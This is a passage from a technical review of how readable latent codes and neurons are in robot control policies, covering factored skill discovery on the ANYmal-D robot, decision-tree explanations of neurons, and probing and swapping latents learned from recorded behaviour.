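Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, tested factored codes on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. They trained the policy in simulation, with factors such as the robot's position, velocity, turning rate, height and tilt, then ran it on the robot with no further training. A person set the components by hand, and the robot walked, turned, crouched and tilted. It also combined these movements, walking while tilting its body and crouching while turning.

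This is the most direct demonstration in this line of work that a person can use such a code. However, it doesn't include a count of how often a command had the expected effect or a test with people new to the controls.

The main change from DUSDi is that the designer picks a training method for each factor. METRA suits a position with no limits because it rewards travel, while DIAYN rewards distinguishable values and so suits a factor with a limited range, such as the turning rate. Cathomen and colleagues compared the options in simulation, measuring how widely the skills' average positions and turning rates varied. They also trained higher-level controllers to steer the robot to goals up to 15 metres away.

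| Training method | Variety of positions | Variety of turning rates | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, undivided state | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3.4% |
| METRA, undivided state | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30.0% |
| DIAYN for each factor | 1.36 | 1.81 | 3.9% |
| METRA for each factor | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9.0% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 79.7% |

The mixed version is the only one that does fairly well on both measures of variety, and navigation seems to require that. It is not the best on either measure, although the paper describes it as outperforming the others. Its navigation success rate came close to the 87.1% of a controller built on hand-designed walking skills, though the reported spread is large for both.

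Three further additions affect how readable the code is. The first is a reward for a calm, upright stance, which the researchers call style and treat as one more factor. With it, the share of steps on which a thigh touched something fell from 4.04% to 0.03%. The codes also became more reliable. The match between the position code and the robot's movement, measured in METRA's learned map, rose from 0.27 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

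The second addition gives the policy a weight for each factor, indicating how much that factor matters at the moment. The weights help when commands conflict, but anyone reading the latent code must also check them, since a component with a low weight may have little effect. In a harder test, the researchers split the position into four quadrants, with a component for each. The robot can be in only one quadrant at a time, and the weights made no significant difference in this test.

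The third is symmetry. ANYmal-D looks much the same when mirrored left to right or front to back. The program adds mirrored copies of every recorded movement to the training data, each with a mirrored code. For the turning rate, mirroring swaps two parts of the code, so if (1, 0) turns the robot left, (0, 1) should turn it right at the same rate.

For a two-number position code, symmetry also removes most of the ambiguity about rotation. Left-right mirroring keeps the first number and reverses the sign of the second. The code (1, 0) is then its own mirror image, so the movement it produces must be too, which means straight forwards or backwards. Rotating the code by 45 degrees would break this mirroring rule. Symmetry thus provides the kind of extra information that disentanglement requires under Locatello and colleagues' theorem, and it comes from the robot's shape instead of from labels.

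Symmetry left the scores for DIAYN's factors about the same and often lowered those for METRA's. But when the researchers plotted the tilt that each code produced, the mapping looked orderly with symmetry and arbitrary without it. Robots trained without symmetry also tended to favour turning in one direction. This is some of the clearest evidence that the usual training scores can fail to reflect an improvement that matters to someone reading the codes.

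Symmetry can also hinder learning. When Cathomen and colleagues added a factor for the position of each foot, symmetry stopped the robot from learning to lift a single foot. Without symmetry, the robot learned to lift one foot, but not the other three.

They also found that if a code stays fixed for a whole episode, as in DIAYN, the robot may keep doing the same thing when someone later changes the code. They suspect that the policy infers the skill from the robot's state and ignores the code. Drawing new codes several times per episode made the robot respond to changes. Anyone who reads codes during deployment needs the robot to respond this way, and a test that keeps each code fixed for a whole episode can't detect when it doesn't.

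### Who supplies the factors

All of these methods start from a division of the state made by a person or a simulator. Hu and colleagues say such divisions are naturally available in many environments. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah object that DUSDi's factors were carefully engineered, and that its designers used knowledge of the later tasks to filter what the skills could affect.

SUSD assigns one factor to each object and gives more weight to the factors whose changes are hardest to predict. In the paper that introduced it, SUSD generally did better than DUSDi on tasks in Multi-Particle and the kitchen, and its agents visited many more positions. In the kitchen, agents given random SUSD codes sometimes put the butter in the pot, which never happened with random DUSDi codes. The evaluation doesn't include DCI, so it is unclear how much separation SUSD loses by not requiring the components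 to act independently.

How the state is divided also affects SUSD's performance. In 2D Gunner, splitting the agent's factor into two random halves lowered performance, and so did merging the agent with its ammunition. In Multi-Particle, treating each agent and its station as one factor worked better than separating them. That choice relies on knowing that the tasks require each agent to use its own station.

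A robot with only a camera has no list of factors. To try DUSDi on 64 × 64 images of Multi-Particle, Hu and colleagues first trained an encoder to pick out the objects. On two tasks, the skills worked about as well as those learned from the true state, so extracted factors can be good enough for control, at least in a simple scene of coloured circles.

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, find the factors by comparing what happens after each of the agent's actions with what happens when it does nothing. If one switch turns a lamp on and another changes its colour, this comparison separates brightness from colour without labels. The method recovered the known factors from images in three small benchmarks. Under certain conditions, it provably identifies the factors up to their order and a reversible transformation of each one.

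One of those conditions is that each action changes at most one factor relative to doing nothing. Picking up a key in a grid world meets this condition, but a command to one of ANYmal-D's twelve joints can change the robot's height, tilt and velocity together. The method would therefore need a different set of actions to find the factors that Cathomen and colleagues chose by hand.

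## Behaviours extracted from the controller itself

A controller trained for a single task has no latent code to set, and often no one has listed the factors of its behaviour. But its neurons' outputs change with what the robot is doing, and a person could try to read those instead. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, do this for small controllers and derive the factors from the neurons. (The first author is not the Wang of the SkiLD paper.) They hypothesise that a controller is easier to interpret if each neuron handles one strategy, such as recovering from a slip. To test this, they check whether networks with more disentangled neurons also have simpler explanations. The study appeared in 2023 under the title *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*.

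### Turning a neuron into rules

The method handles one neuron at a time:

1. Run the trained controller, and record the state of the world and the neuron's response at every step.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the response from the state. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one state variable with a threshold.
3. Write each path through the tree as a rule, with its conditions joined by "and". Each rule counts as one behaviour.
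4. Train a classifier to go the other way, from the neuron's response to the path.

The last step is for deployed robots, where the true state may be unavailable. For example, a driving controller may receive only camera images, while its rules use speed and distance from the centre of the lane.

One of the test tasks is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The state has two variables, the angle (0 when upright, in radians) and the angular velocity (positive when clockwise). For one neuron, the tree has five paths:

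| Rule | Angular velocity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 or less | any |
| 2 | −0.33 to 0.44 | any |
| 3 | above 0.44 | −1.31 or less |
| 4 | above 0.44 | −1.31 to 1.44 |
| 5 | above 0.44 | above 1.44 |

If the pendulum is near the top, at 0.5 radians, and turning clockwise at 1 radian per second, rule 4 applies. At 2 radians and the same velocity, rule 5 applies. If it is turning counterclockwise faster than 0.33 radians per second, rule 1 applies at every angle, so the tree separates positions only during clockwise swings.

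The rules are short and use familiar terms. They describe the pendulum's situation but leave out the torque the controller applies, so someone who has only a rule has to guess the action. Wang and colleagues identified the strategies by also plotting how the pendulum moves from each state.

Inferring the rule from a neuron's response is also unreliable, because the response is a single number and two paths may produce similar numbers. Wang and colleagues checked what share of the conditions in the inferred rule were true at that moment. On the pendulum, the averages for different networks ranged from 0.24 to 0.47, so most of the conditions were false. On two harder tasks, the averages were between 0.48 and 0.62.

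### Three scores built on the rules

The first score, neuron-response variance, measures how consistently a neuron responds within each behaviour. It rescales the neuron's responses to a range of 0 to 1, takes the variance within each path, and averages over paths and neurons. Lower is better. On the pendulum it was between 0.022 and 0.033, which is a typical spread of 15% to 18% of the neuron's range. With four or five paths sharing that range, the responses of neighbouring paths are likely to overlap, which probably explains many of the false conditions.

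This variance is close to the error that the tree-fitting program is designed to reduce. Adding paths to a tree lowers the variance, so a better score for any one neuron tends to come with a longer explanation. When Wang and colleagues let a path cover as little as 1% of the data instead of 10%, the variance for the same network fell from 0.024 to 0.015.

The other two scores adapt the mutual information gap and modularity, which both need a list of factors. Wang and colleagues pool the paths of all the neurons and treat each path as a yes-or-no factor, but these factors often overlap. Suppose a robot has four equally likely speeds. One neuron switches on for the two fastest (path A) and another only for the very fastest (path B). Each neuron tracks exactly one path, but the second also carries 0.31 bits about path A, because a robot at top speed is always on both paths. The ordinary normalised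 gap for path A would be 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, and the penalty comes entirely from the choice of factors.

The calibrated gap removes this penalty. Let P_k stand for whether the robot is on path k, and B_j for the path that neuron j carries the most information about. Then

gap for path k = [I(z_i\*;P_k) − max over other neurons j of I(z_j;P_k|B_j)] / H(P_k)

where z_i\* is the response of the neuron most informative about path k. The second term counts only what another neuron adds to knowledge of its own best path. In the example, the second neuron adds nothing about A to someone who already knows B, so the gap is 1. The exact term is hard to compute, and Wang and colleagues replace it with I(z_j;P_k) − I(P_k;B_j), or zero if that is negative. This can't exceed the true value, so the substitution can only make the controller look more disentangled.

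The correction also fails to penalise duplicate neurons. If two neurons are exact copies that both switch on for path A, the original gap is 0, because the second neuron carries as much information about the path as the first. In the calibrated version, the copy contributes nothing because its own best path is also A, so the gap rises to 1. Near-copies do occur. In the CfC pendulum network described below, two of the four neurons have trees that split the angle at almost the same place, −0.03 and −0.05.

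Modularity gets the same correction:

M_i = 1 − Σ_{k≠k\*} I(z_i;P_k|P_k\*)² / [(K − 1) × I(z_i;P_k\*)²]

Here k\* is the neuron's best path and K is the number of paths in the whole network. With ten neurons and five or six paths each, K is about 57. A neuron that carries half as much information about each of five other paths as about its best one would still score 0.98. The averages for all the networks and tasks lie between 0.90 and 0.99, so this score does little to distinguish them.

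### Six kinds of network

Wang and colleagues trained six kinds of small network on three tasks: the pendulum, the simulated cheetah, and keeping a simulated car in its lane using camera images. The layer they interpreted had 4 neurons for the pendulum, 10 for the cheetah and 8 for lane-keeping. One network is fully connected and has no memory. GRU and LSTM are standard networks with memory, and ODE-RNN and CfC are designed for continuous time. The sixth, the neural circuit policy (NCP), has sparse connections in a layout inspired by a worm's nervous system. Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus, who co-wrote the paper, had helped develop the NCP.

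Each cell gives the calibrated gap, followed by the average number of paths per neuron:

| Network | Pendulum | Cheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.30; 5.00 | 0.18; 5.66 | 0.14; 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.28; 4.90 | 0.18; 5.78 | 0.16; 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.23; 4.75 | 0.15; 5.62 | 0.20; 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.31; 4.90 | 0.19; 6.00 | 0.16; 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.29; 4.70 | 0.16; 5.94 | 0.14; 5.50 |
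| NCP | 0.37; 3.45 | 0.22; 3.94 | 0.39; 4.12 |

The NCP has the largest gap on every task and the fewest paths on two of them. Its lead is less clear on the other scores, where the LSTM has the lowest variance on the pendulum and the highest modularity in driving, and the GRU has slightly smaller explanations than the NCP in driving. The result depends somewhat on how the trees are fitted. The NCP had the largest gap in four of the five settings that Wang and colleagues tried on the pendulum, but the fully connected network had a larger gap than the NCP when every path had to cover at least 20% of the data.

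On the cheetah, the LSTM's variance was almost the same as the NCP's (0.0108 and 0.0107), but the LSTM's gap was the smallest of all. Its neurons responded consistently within each behaviour, but it was hard to identify the behaviour from their responses.

### Correlation with the size of the explanation

Wang and colleagues compared their scores with three measures of explanation quality. Vertical size is the number of paths per neuron, and horizontal size is the number of conditions in a path. The third measure counts "cognitive chunks", the new symbols a reader meets, which here are state variables. Smaller is better for all three. The table gives rank correlations, with signs adjusted so that a positive number means better disentanglement goes with smaller explanations.

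| Task and score | Vertical size | Horizontal size | Cognitive chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: variance | −0.146 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Pendulum: information gap | 0.427 | 0.505 | 0.449 |
| Pendulum: modularity | −0.114 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| Cheetah: variance | 0.512 | 0.456 | 0.443 |
| Cheetah: information gap | 0.422 | 0.504 | 0.481 |
| Cheetah: modularity | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| Driving: variance | 0.371 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
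| Driving: information gap | 0.657 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Driving: modularity | 0.257 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

On the pendulum, only the information gap correlates more than weakly with explanation size. It also does best in eight of the nine comparisons, all except the number of paths on the cheetah. Taken at face value, this moderately supports the idea that disentangled controllers are easier to interpret, at least for one of the three scores.

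But much of the pattern seems to come from one network, the NCP. The averages for the other five networks show no consistent link between a larger gap and fewer paths. The rank correlation is −0.46 on the pendulum, −0.70 on the cheetah and 0.60 in driving. The study may therefore show mainly that NCPs differ from the other networks.

The high correlations in driving also rest on only six data points, one for each network. With so few points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of significance. One of the six networks, the ODE-RNN, had not learned to drive and covered only 42% of the route. Wang and colleagues suggest that disentanglement and explanation quality correlate more strongly on harder tasks, but three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

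A bigger problem is that the disentanglement and explanation scores both depend on the trees. Suppose noise leaves only four distinguishable levels in a neuron's response. If its tree has two equally likely paths with two levels each, the response always identifies the path, and the gap is 1 when no other neuron interferes. If the tree has eight equally likely paths, two paths share each level, and the gap falls to 0.54. The tree with fewer paths does better on both scores, so some correlation would appear even if neither score were related to human understanding.

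A small tree can also mean that the method failed. Wang and colleagues allow at most three questions in a row, so no neuron can have more than eight paths, however complicated its behaviour. Pruning also removes questions that improve the prediction too little. In the NCP that drove the car, one neuron's tree never split, so it counts as the smallest possible explanation even though it explains nothing about the neuron's behaviour.

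### From smaller rules to human understanding

The case for using explanation size comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants read sets of rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens and answered questions such as what a given alien should eat. Among the 367 people who passed the practice questions, each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each extra cognitive chunk added about six seconds. People also rated the longer explanations as harder to use. None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy.

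At one second per line, the NCP's advantage of 1.3 to 1.6 paths per neuron on the pendulum would save a reader less than two seconds. The measures also don't match exactly. Lage and colleagues define horizontal size as the number of terms in a rule's conclusion, because people could skim the conditions quickly, whereas Wang and colleagues count the conditions. A cognitive chunk was originally a new concept built from several inputs, such as a name for "rainy and grumpy", not a single variable like speed. The experiment measured how fast people apply the aliens' rules, which were correct by design, so it didn't test whether a rule describes a neuron accurately.

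Wang and colleagues ran a small study with ten people. Participants saw the car's camera view and the rules inferred from the neurons, then predicted which of two steering angles, one left and one right, the controller would choose. They were right 64.8% of the time with the NCP's rules and 60.3% with those of other networks, a difference that could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules help, because both figures are above 50%. But the camera view alone shows which way the road bends, and they report no score for people who saw only the camera view.

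Researchers still use size as a proxy for interpretability. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts the leaves in a tree. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reports that its rules for a video game need 2.5 to 3 checks per decision, compared with 23.56 for an earlier system. That count covers only the rules that choose among skills, and the skills are unexplained neural networks.

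### Testing what a neuron does

Some of Wang and colleagues' better evidence does not come from correlations. In the cheetah's NCP, one neuron had a rule that seemed to describe the start of a forward flip. One step after the neuron's response fell in the matching range, the reward for forward movement was higher than at other times (7.15 versus 5.36), but four steps after, it was lower (5.00 versus 6.66). This is what one would expect if the robot lunges forward and then lands badly. Someone monitoring only this neuron's response could have predicted the loss of speed.

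They also removed neurons from the driving NCP one at a time. The rules suggested that three of the eight were unimportant, since two depended mostly on the car's speed and the third was the one whose tree never split. The car still covered at least 97% of the route when any one of these three was removed, but only 3% to 29% when any one of the other five was removed. The rules therefore helped predict which neurons the controller needed, even though they were often wrong about the state at a given moment.

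*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) matches neurons directly to logical formulas. In an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, one neuron was active almost exactly when both legs touched the ground. Another matched its formula even better, with an overlap of 0.999 out of 1, but that formula combines five conditions on spin, sideways speed, height and leg contact. Although the terms are familiar, few people could keep the whole formula in mind. In wider networks, neurons matched their formulas less closely, although the agents performed about as well.

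Larger controllers may be harder to interpret this way. Wang and colleagues applied their scores to a transformer with 128 neurons in the chosen layer. Its variance (0.007) and modularity (0.981) were excellent and its gap (0.167) was slightly below average, but they acknowledge that so many neurons produce far more rules than a person can comfortably read. They suggest summarising the layer with about ten principal components, which keep 82% of the variation. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) interprets groups of neurons instead.

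In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the most careful test of tree-based rules so far, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted trees to the neurons of a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. In one layer, the trees fitted 913 of 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. The team then switched off the neurons whose rules described a particular pattern of pieces that makes a move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules pick out neurons that matter for the right pattern, but in most positions other parts of the network kept the move's probability above that threshold.

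Neurons can be readable without being disentangled. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) compared 19-neuron networks on lane keeping. The networks were related to the NCP, but every neuron was connected to every other. One of their interpretability measures was how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with the path of the road, which averaged between 0.65 and 0.77 for the two versions they favour. A neuron whose activity follows the bends in the road is easy to read, but if most of the 19 do this, they carry largely the same information.

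## Probing and swapping latents learned from recorded behaviour

Many recent robot models learn from recordings, such as demonstrations, videos of people at work or laps of a racetrack. As in trajectory-first skill discovery, an encoder computes their latents from the behaviour itself, so latent and behaviour are correlated even if the policy ignores the latent. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the latent controls the behaviour than it would be in DIAYN, which draws its codes at random. If left turns go with one DIAYN code, the code must be causing them.

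Researchers offer three kinds of evidence that a latent learned from recorded behaviour is readable. A plot shows that similar behaviours have latents close together. A probe predicts a known quantity, such as speed, from the latent. A swap tests whether replacing all or part of the latent changes the behaviour as expected.

In an early example, *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained a simulated car on 80 recorded drives in which a person took a turn in either the inside or the outside lane. The policy had a code with two settings, and training rewarded it for driving like the person and for making the code easy to guess. Without any labels, one setting came to select the inside lane and the other the outside lane. In a second set of drives, the settings selected the side on which the car passed another vehicle. The network that guessed the code also sorted the person's actions by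 passing side with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for a network trained with labels. The evidence that the code controls the car is a plot of its paths, which separate clearly by setting with a few exceptions.

### Pictures of a latent space

Eight-dimensional latents can't be plotted directly, so researchers project them onto two dimensions, often with t-SNE or the related UMAP. Both methods prioritise keeping each point's nearest neighbours close to it over preserving other distances. t-SNE also adjusts what counts as "near" to how crowded each region is, so a tight clump of 100 latents and a loose cloud of 100 can appear about the same size. The distance between the two groups in the plot is also a poor guide to the real distance.

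Anakewat and colleagues used t-SNE to compare their latents with those of a rival method, SUPE, on recordings of a kitchen robot and simulated ants. Their latents covered more of the plot, and they suggest that this may reflect more diverse skills. But the two encoders learned separately, so positions in one latent space don't correspond to positions in the other. Even a real difference in spread would not show that the skills were more diverse, because the distance between two latents need not match the difference between the behaviours a policy produces from them. They also report that moving gradually from one latent to another smoothly changed an ant's direction or speed. This is better evidence because it concerns what the ant did, but they give no score for it.

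Latents can also cluster by task without encoding skills. If they are learned from video and each task has its own background, they may separate the tasks neatly while encoding only the background.

In *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026) recorded a simulated cheetah under many policies and scored each run on two returns (total rewards), one for moving forward and one for saving energy. Their encoder turns a sample of states and actions from a run into a latent, and a policy has to reproduce the behaviour from that latent. An extra term in the training objective places the latents of runs with similar returns closer together than those of runs with different returns.

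In the UMAP plot, returns change gradually across this latent space, while the latents of a plain variational autoencoder show no such order. A linear model that predicted the returns of unseen policies had a mean squared error of 0.201 with the full method and 0.850 with the plain autoencoder. Li and colleagues supplied the order in the plot, however, by using the returns as labels during training.

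### What a probe can find

The linear model in that comparison is a probe. Researchers also use probes to study latent actions, the codes for what changes between video frames. *CARE* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to produce latent actions without records of the robot's commands. The model receives an image and a written instruction. One decoder uses its latent to predict the features of the next frame, and another uses it to predict where 256 points in the image will move. The second task is there because a latent trained only to predict frames can store any difference between them, including changes the robot did not cause.

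Shi and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the robot's real actions from the latents. They compared its mean squared error with the errors for two earlier methods, CoMo and LAPA, on four sets of simulated tasks:

| Tasks | CARE | CoMo | LAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.647 | 0.839 | 1.241 |
| Spatial | 0.717 | 0.881 | 0.924 |
| Object | 0.690 | 0.662 | 1.136 |
| Long | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.741 |

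CARE has the lowest error on three sets and CoMo on the fourth. The paper calls this linear probing, but the probe is a multilayer network, which can also find information too scrambled for a person to read. The paper also doesn't report the error of a guess that ignores the latent. If the actions had a variance of 1, always guessing the average would give an error of 1, which is lower than LAPA's on two of the sets.

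In a second test, a network had to predict a semantic label for a recording from different inputs:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First frame | 0.310 |
| First frame, repeated ten times | 0.326 |
| First frame and nine LAPA latents | 0.641 |
| First frame and nine CoMo latents | 0.712 |
| First frame and the nine frames after it | 0.804 |
| First frame and nine CARE latents | 0.842 |

The first row is a useful baseline because it measures how much the scene reveals about the label. CARE's latents beat the raw frames, which is odd, since a latent computed only from those frames can make their information easier to find but can't add to it. However, CARE's model also receives the instruction, so if the labels describe the task, the latents may simply encode part of the instruction.

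Even a perfect probe shows only that a latent contains information, not that the policy uses it. Suppose a latent has two numbers, one tracking the robot's speed and the other the colour of the wall, and the policy multiplies the second by zero. A probe can recover the colour with an R² of 1, yet changing the second number has no effect on the robot's behaviour. If the recorded robot always drove slowly in the red room, a probe could also predict speed from the second number, and a reader might wrongly conclude that this number controls speed.

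*UniLAP* (2026) controls for this sort of shortcut by comparing the policy's latent with a random projection of the image features, which shows how well the scene's appearance alone predicts the actions. The latent predicted them far better. On two datasets, its R² was 62.4% and 56.5% of the R² for a reference latent with access to the next frame, and on a third the two latents had equal R². Appearance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the policy might still use only part of the information.

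Information and use can come apart a long way. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, compared four versions of a model that plans how to push a block. The planner simulates many sequences of actions and picks the one whose final latent is closest to the latent of the goal. Probes for the state and the actions differed by at most 0.03 in R² between the versions, but the success rate ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The planner uses only distances between latents, so it can choose badly even when every relevant quantity is easy to decode. (These latents describe the state of the world, not a skill.)

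Probe accuracy can still be a useful guide to how well a robot policy will perform. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a latent action model on first-person videos of people handling objects, then used each version to help train a robot policy. A linear probe identified the human action with an accuracy of 0.675 to 0.713, depending on the version, and the policies' success on a hard set of simulated robot tasks ranged from 74.2% to 89.3%. The five versions ranked in the same order on both measures.

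*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tests whether a robot policy's behaviour depends on what a probe finds. It fits linear probes to the policy's internal signals, then removes the part of the signal that lies along the probe's direction. If the behaviour stays the same, the policy did not need that part.

### Replacing one latent with another

Removing information can show that a policy depends on it. Putting in different information can also test whether a reader knows what it does.

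Xiang and colleagues swapped latents in their video model, whose decoder predicts the next frame from the current frame and a latent. They inserted the latent from a donor video into another scene and decoded the frames that followed. For comparison, they also decoded each scene with its own latent. In all three pairs of videos, the donor latent changed how the hands and objects moved relative to the camera, while the layout of the scene stayed much the same.

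Three examples judged by eye can't establish how often this works. Even if the researchers had picked the pairs at random, a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed on all three about one time in twenty. The result also concerns video frames, not a robot. The robot policy learns to predict these latents in the first stage of training and switches to predicting robot actions in the second, and the finished policy doesn't take the latents as input. Xiang and colleagues caution that the latents may not match movements that a robot can control separately.

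*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) tests Moto, a robot model that predicts latent-action codes along with arm movements. Replacing the codes with random ones changed the predicted movements by 133% of their average size, so the movements seem to depend on the codes. But the test covered one instruction and 256 pairs of frames, and no robot carried out the movements. The codes were also sensitive to numerical precision. Lowering it changed 74% of them and shifted the movements by 60%, although some of that shift may come from the arithmetic in the action decoder.

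A latent can affect a policy's individual movements but have little effect on whether it succeeds. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one trained policy attempted the same 2,402 simulated episodes with different latents. It succeeded in 2,255 episodes with its normal latents, 2,218 with latents from another episode and 2,170 with random ones. The drops are unlikely to be due to chance, so the policy uses its latents, but it still succeeded 90% of the time with random ones.

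Random latents reduced the number of successes by 85, while latents borrowed from other recordings reduced it by only 37. Borrowed latents may do less harm because some come from episodes similar enough to make them partly right. Random latents may also disrupt the policy simply because they are unlike anything in the training data, so swapping in a latent from another recording is a fairer test of what the latent means.

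A good swap also leaves everything else unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested this on GDLAM, their latent action model, by perturbing one of its four groups of numbers at a time. The intended response scored 0.91, and leakage into the other groups averaged 0.05. The best earlier model scored 0.68 and 0.24, but the earlier models have no groups, so the researchers split each code in half. They acknowledge that a group may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. A group could be perfectly separate from the others and still mix the arm's movement with a change in the lighting.

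The success rate of a swap also depends on how researchers count successes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* injects internal signals from one task into a run of another, then counts the steps on which the robot's action is closer to the injected task's than to the original task's. Its main rate excludes near-ties, which made up 60% of the steps for one model. If 90% of the remaining steps followed the injected task, that would be 36% of all steps. The study also reports a rate that includes near-ties.

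### Swapping one part of a driver's ability

Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*, build swaps into training. Their method, SAIL, models people instead of robots, and "skill" here means how good a person is at something. They recorded 1,545 laps by 95 people in a driving simulator. Each driver has one latent for all their laps, divided into six slices: vehicle handling, gaze control, know-how, control inputs, physical ability and perceptual ability. Each ability also has separate measurements, such as a written test score for know-how.

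To predict a lap, the model blends recorded novice and expert laps on the same track, and the latent sets the blend. Some training steps then make a swap:

1. Pick two drivers, and replace one slice of the first driver's latent, such as gaze control, with the second driver's.
2. Predict a lap from the mixed latent.
3. Use another network to estimate gaze control from the predicted lap.
4. Penalise the model if the estimate differs from the second driver's measurement.

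No real driver has this mixture of abilities, so there is no recorded lap to compare with the prediction. The penalty in step 4 covers only the swapped ability and does not directly discourage side effects on the other five.

Schrum and colleagues used three scores to test the slices. The alignment ratio is a kind of probe, which measures how much better a slice predicts its own measurements than the others. The targeted change index measures whether the changes after a swap are concentrated in the intended features of the lap. The relative influence ratio compares a slice's effect on its own feature with the effects of the other slices on that feature. These are the results for racing, with standard errors in brackets:

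| Score | SAIL | SAIL without swaps | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment ratio | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.24 (0.08) | 2.40 (0.17) |
| Targeted change index | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.10) | 0.78 (0.06) |
| Relative influence ratio | 2.11 (0.46) | 1.76 (0.19) | 1.86 (0.23) |

Without swap training, only the alignment ratio clearly dropped, though the paper describes a substantial drop in all three scores. On the two scores that involve changing the latent, the difference is smaller than SAIL's standard error. The error on ordinary prediction was 2.75 with or without the swaps. In a smaller test on synthetic data and 74 recorded swings by 13 baseball players, every method scored between 0.128 and 0.146 on the targeted change index, so the swaps made little difference.

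A professional coach also rated 22 drivers who were not in the training data, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with SAIL's estimate of overall ability. This is good evidence that one direction in the latent runs from novice to expert, but it doesn't test the six slices. All the swaps also produce only predicted laps. A coach could test a slice by training a driver only in gaze control, then checking whether the driver's laps change as the model predicts.

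### Predicting the change before making it

A stronger test would combine prediction with intervention:

1. Work out a reading rule from one set of codes. Use it to write down what a new change of code should do, such as "raise the speed by 0.5 metres per second and leave heading and body height alone".
2. Choose many starting states, including some unlike those in the recordings, because a code's effect can depend on where the robot starts.
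3. From each starting state, run the policy with the old code and again with the new one, and keep everything else the same.
4. Measure the change in speed, and also in heading, height and anything else a person would care about.

Averaging the effect of a swap over starting states can hide how often the prediction holds. Suppose a swap is predicted to raise the speed by 0.5, and it does so from 80 of 100 starting states but lowers the speed by 0.5 from the other 20. The average is a rise of 0.3, which looks like a weak effect even though the prediction was exactly right 80% of the time. Side effects can also cancel out. If the heading swings 20 degrees left from half the starting states and 20 degrees right from the others, the average change is zero. It is better to count how often the prediction holds and to average the size of each side effect regardless of its direction. A second run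 with the old code provides a baseline for these sizes. If the heading differs by 15 degrees between two runs with the same code, much of the 20 degrees may be ordinary variation.

The edit itself should not disturb anything else in the network. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes one way to ensure this. A sparse autoencoder translates a network's internal signal h into a long list of features z, few of which are active at once. The method multiplies the chosen features by a factor (0 switches them off, 2 doubles them) to get z′, then adds only the resulting difference to the signal:

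h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Dec is the decoder that turns features back into a signal. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in h. The researchers then run the policy with the edited signal and measure how the policy behaves.

The study by Li, Rozada and Ribeiro comes closest to the combined test. In one of their tasks, the cheetah started with a latent that gave a forward return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000. The aim was a forward return of 6,000 with an energy return of at least −3,000. A program searched for a latent whose predicted returns met both conditions, and the policy then ran with that latent in the simulator.

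Across 100 such tasks, the search found a suitable latent 98% of the time, according to its predictions. In the actual runs, the forward return missed its target by 11.67%, and violations of the energy limit averaged 0.13%. With a plain variational autoencoder, the search succeeded 11% of the time, the return missed its target by 40.8%, and violations averaged 44.13%.

This covers much of the test, because the prediction comes before the run and the measurements come from what the cheetah did. But the tasks varied the initial latent and the targets, not where the cheetah started. Energy use was also a stated limit rather than a side effect that no one asked about. And we can't tell from two totals whether the cheetah ran upright or slid on its back.

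Li and colleagues also found that when the search could move freely, it drifted to latents unlike those of the recorded runs, and the predicted returns no longer matched the real ones. They reduced the problem by restricting each step to directions in which nearby recorded latents vary. A rule for reading skills from latents may fail in the same way if someone moves a latent value outside the range of the recordings.

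Schrum and colleagues come closer to testing side effects, but only in predicted laps. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports many actual runs but doesn't predict what a borrowed latent will make the robot do. The full test would be practical in a simulator. Running ten new codes once each and the old code twice from each of 100 starting states would take 1,200 runs, about half as many as that study used for each kind of latent.
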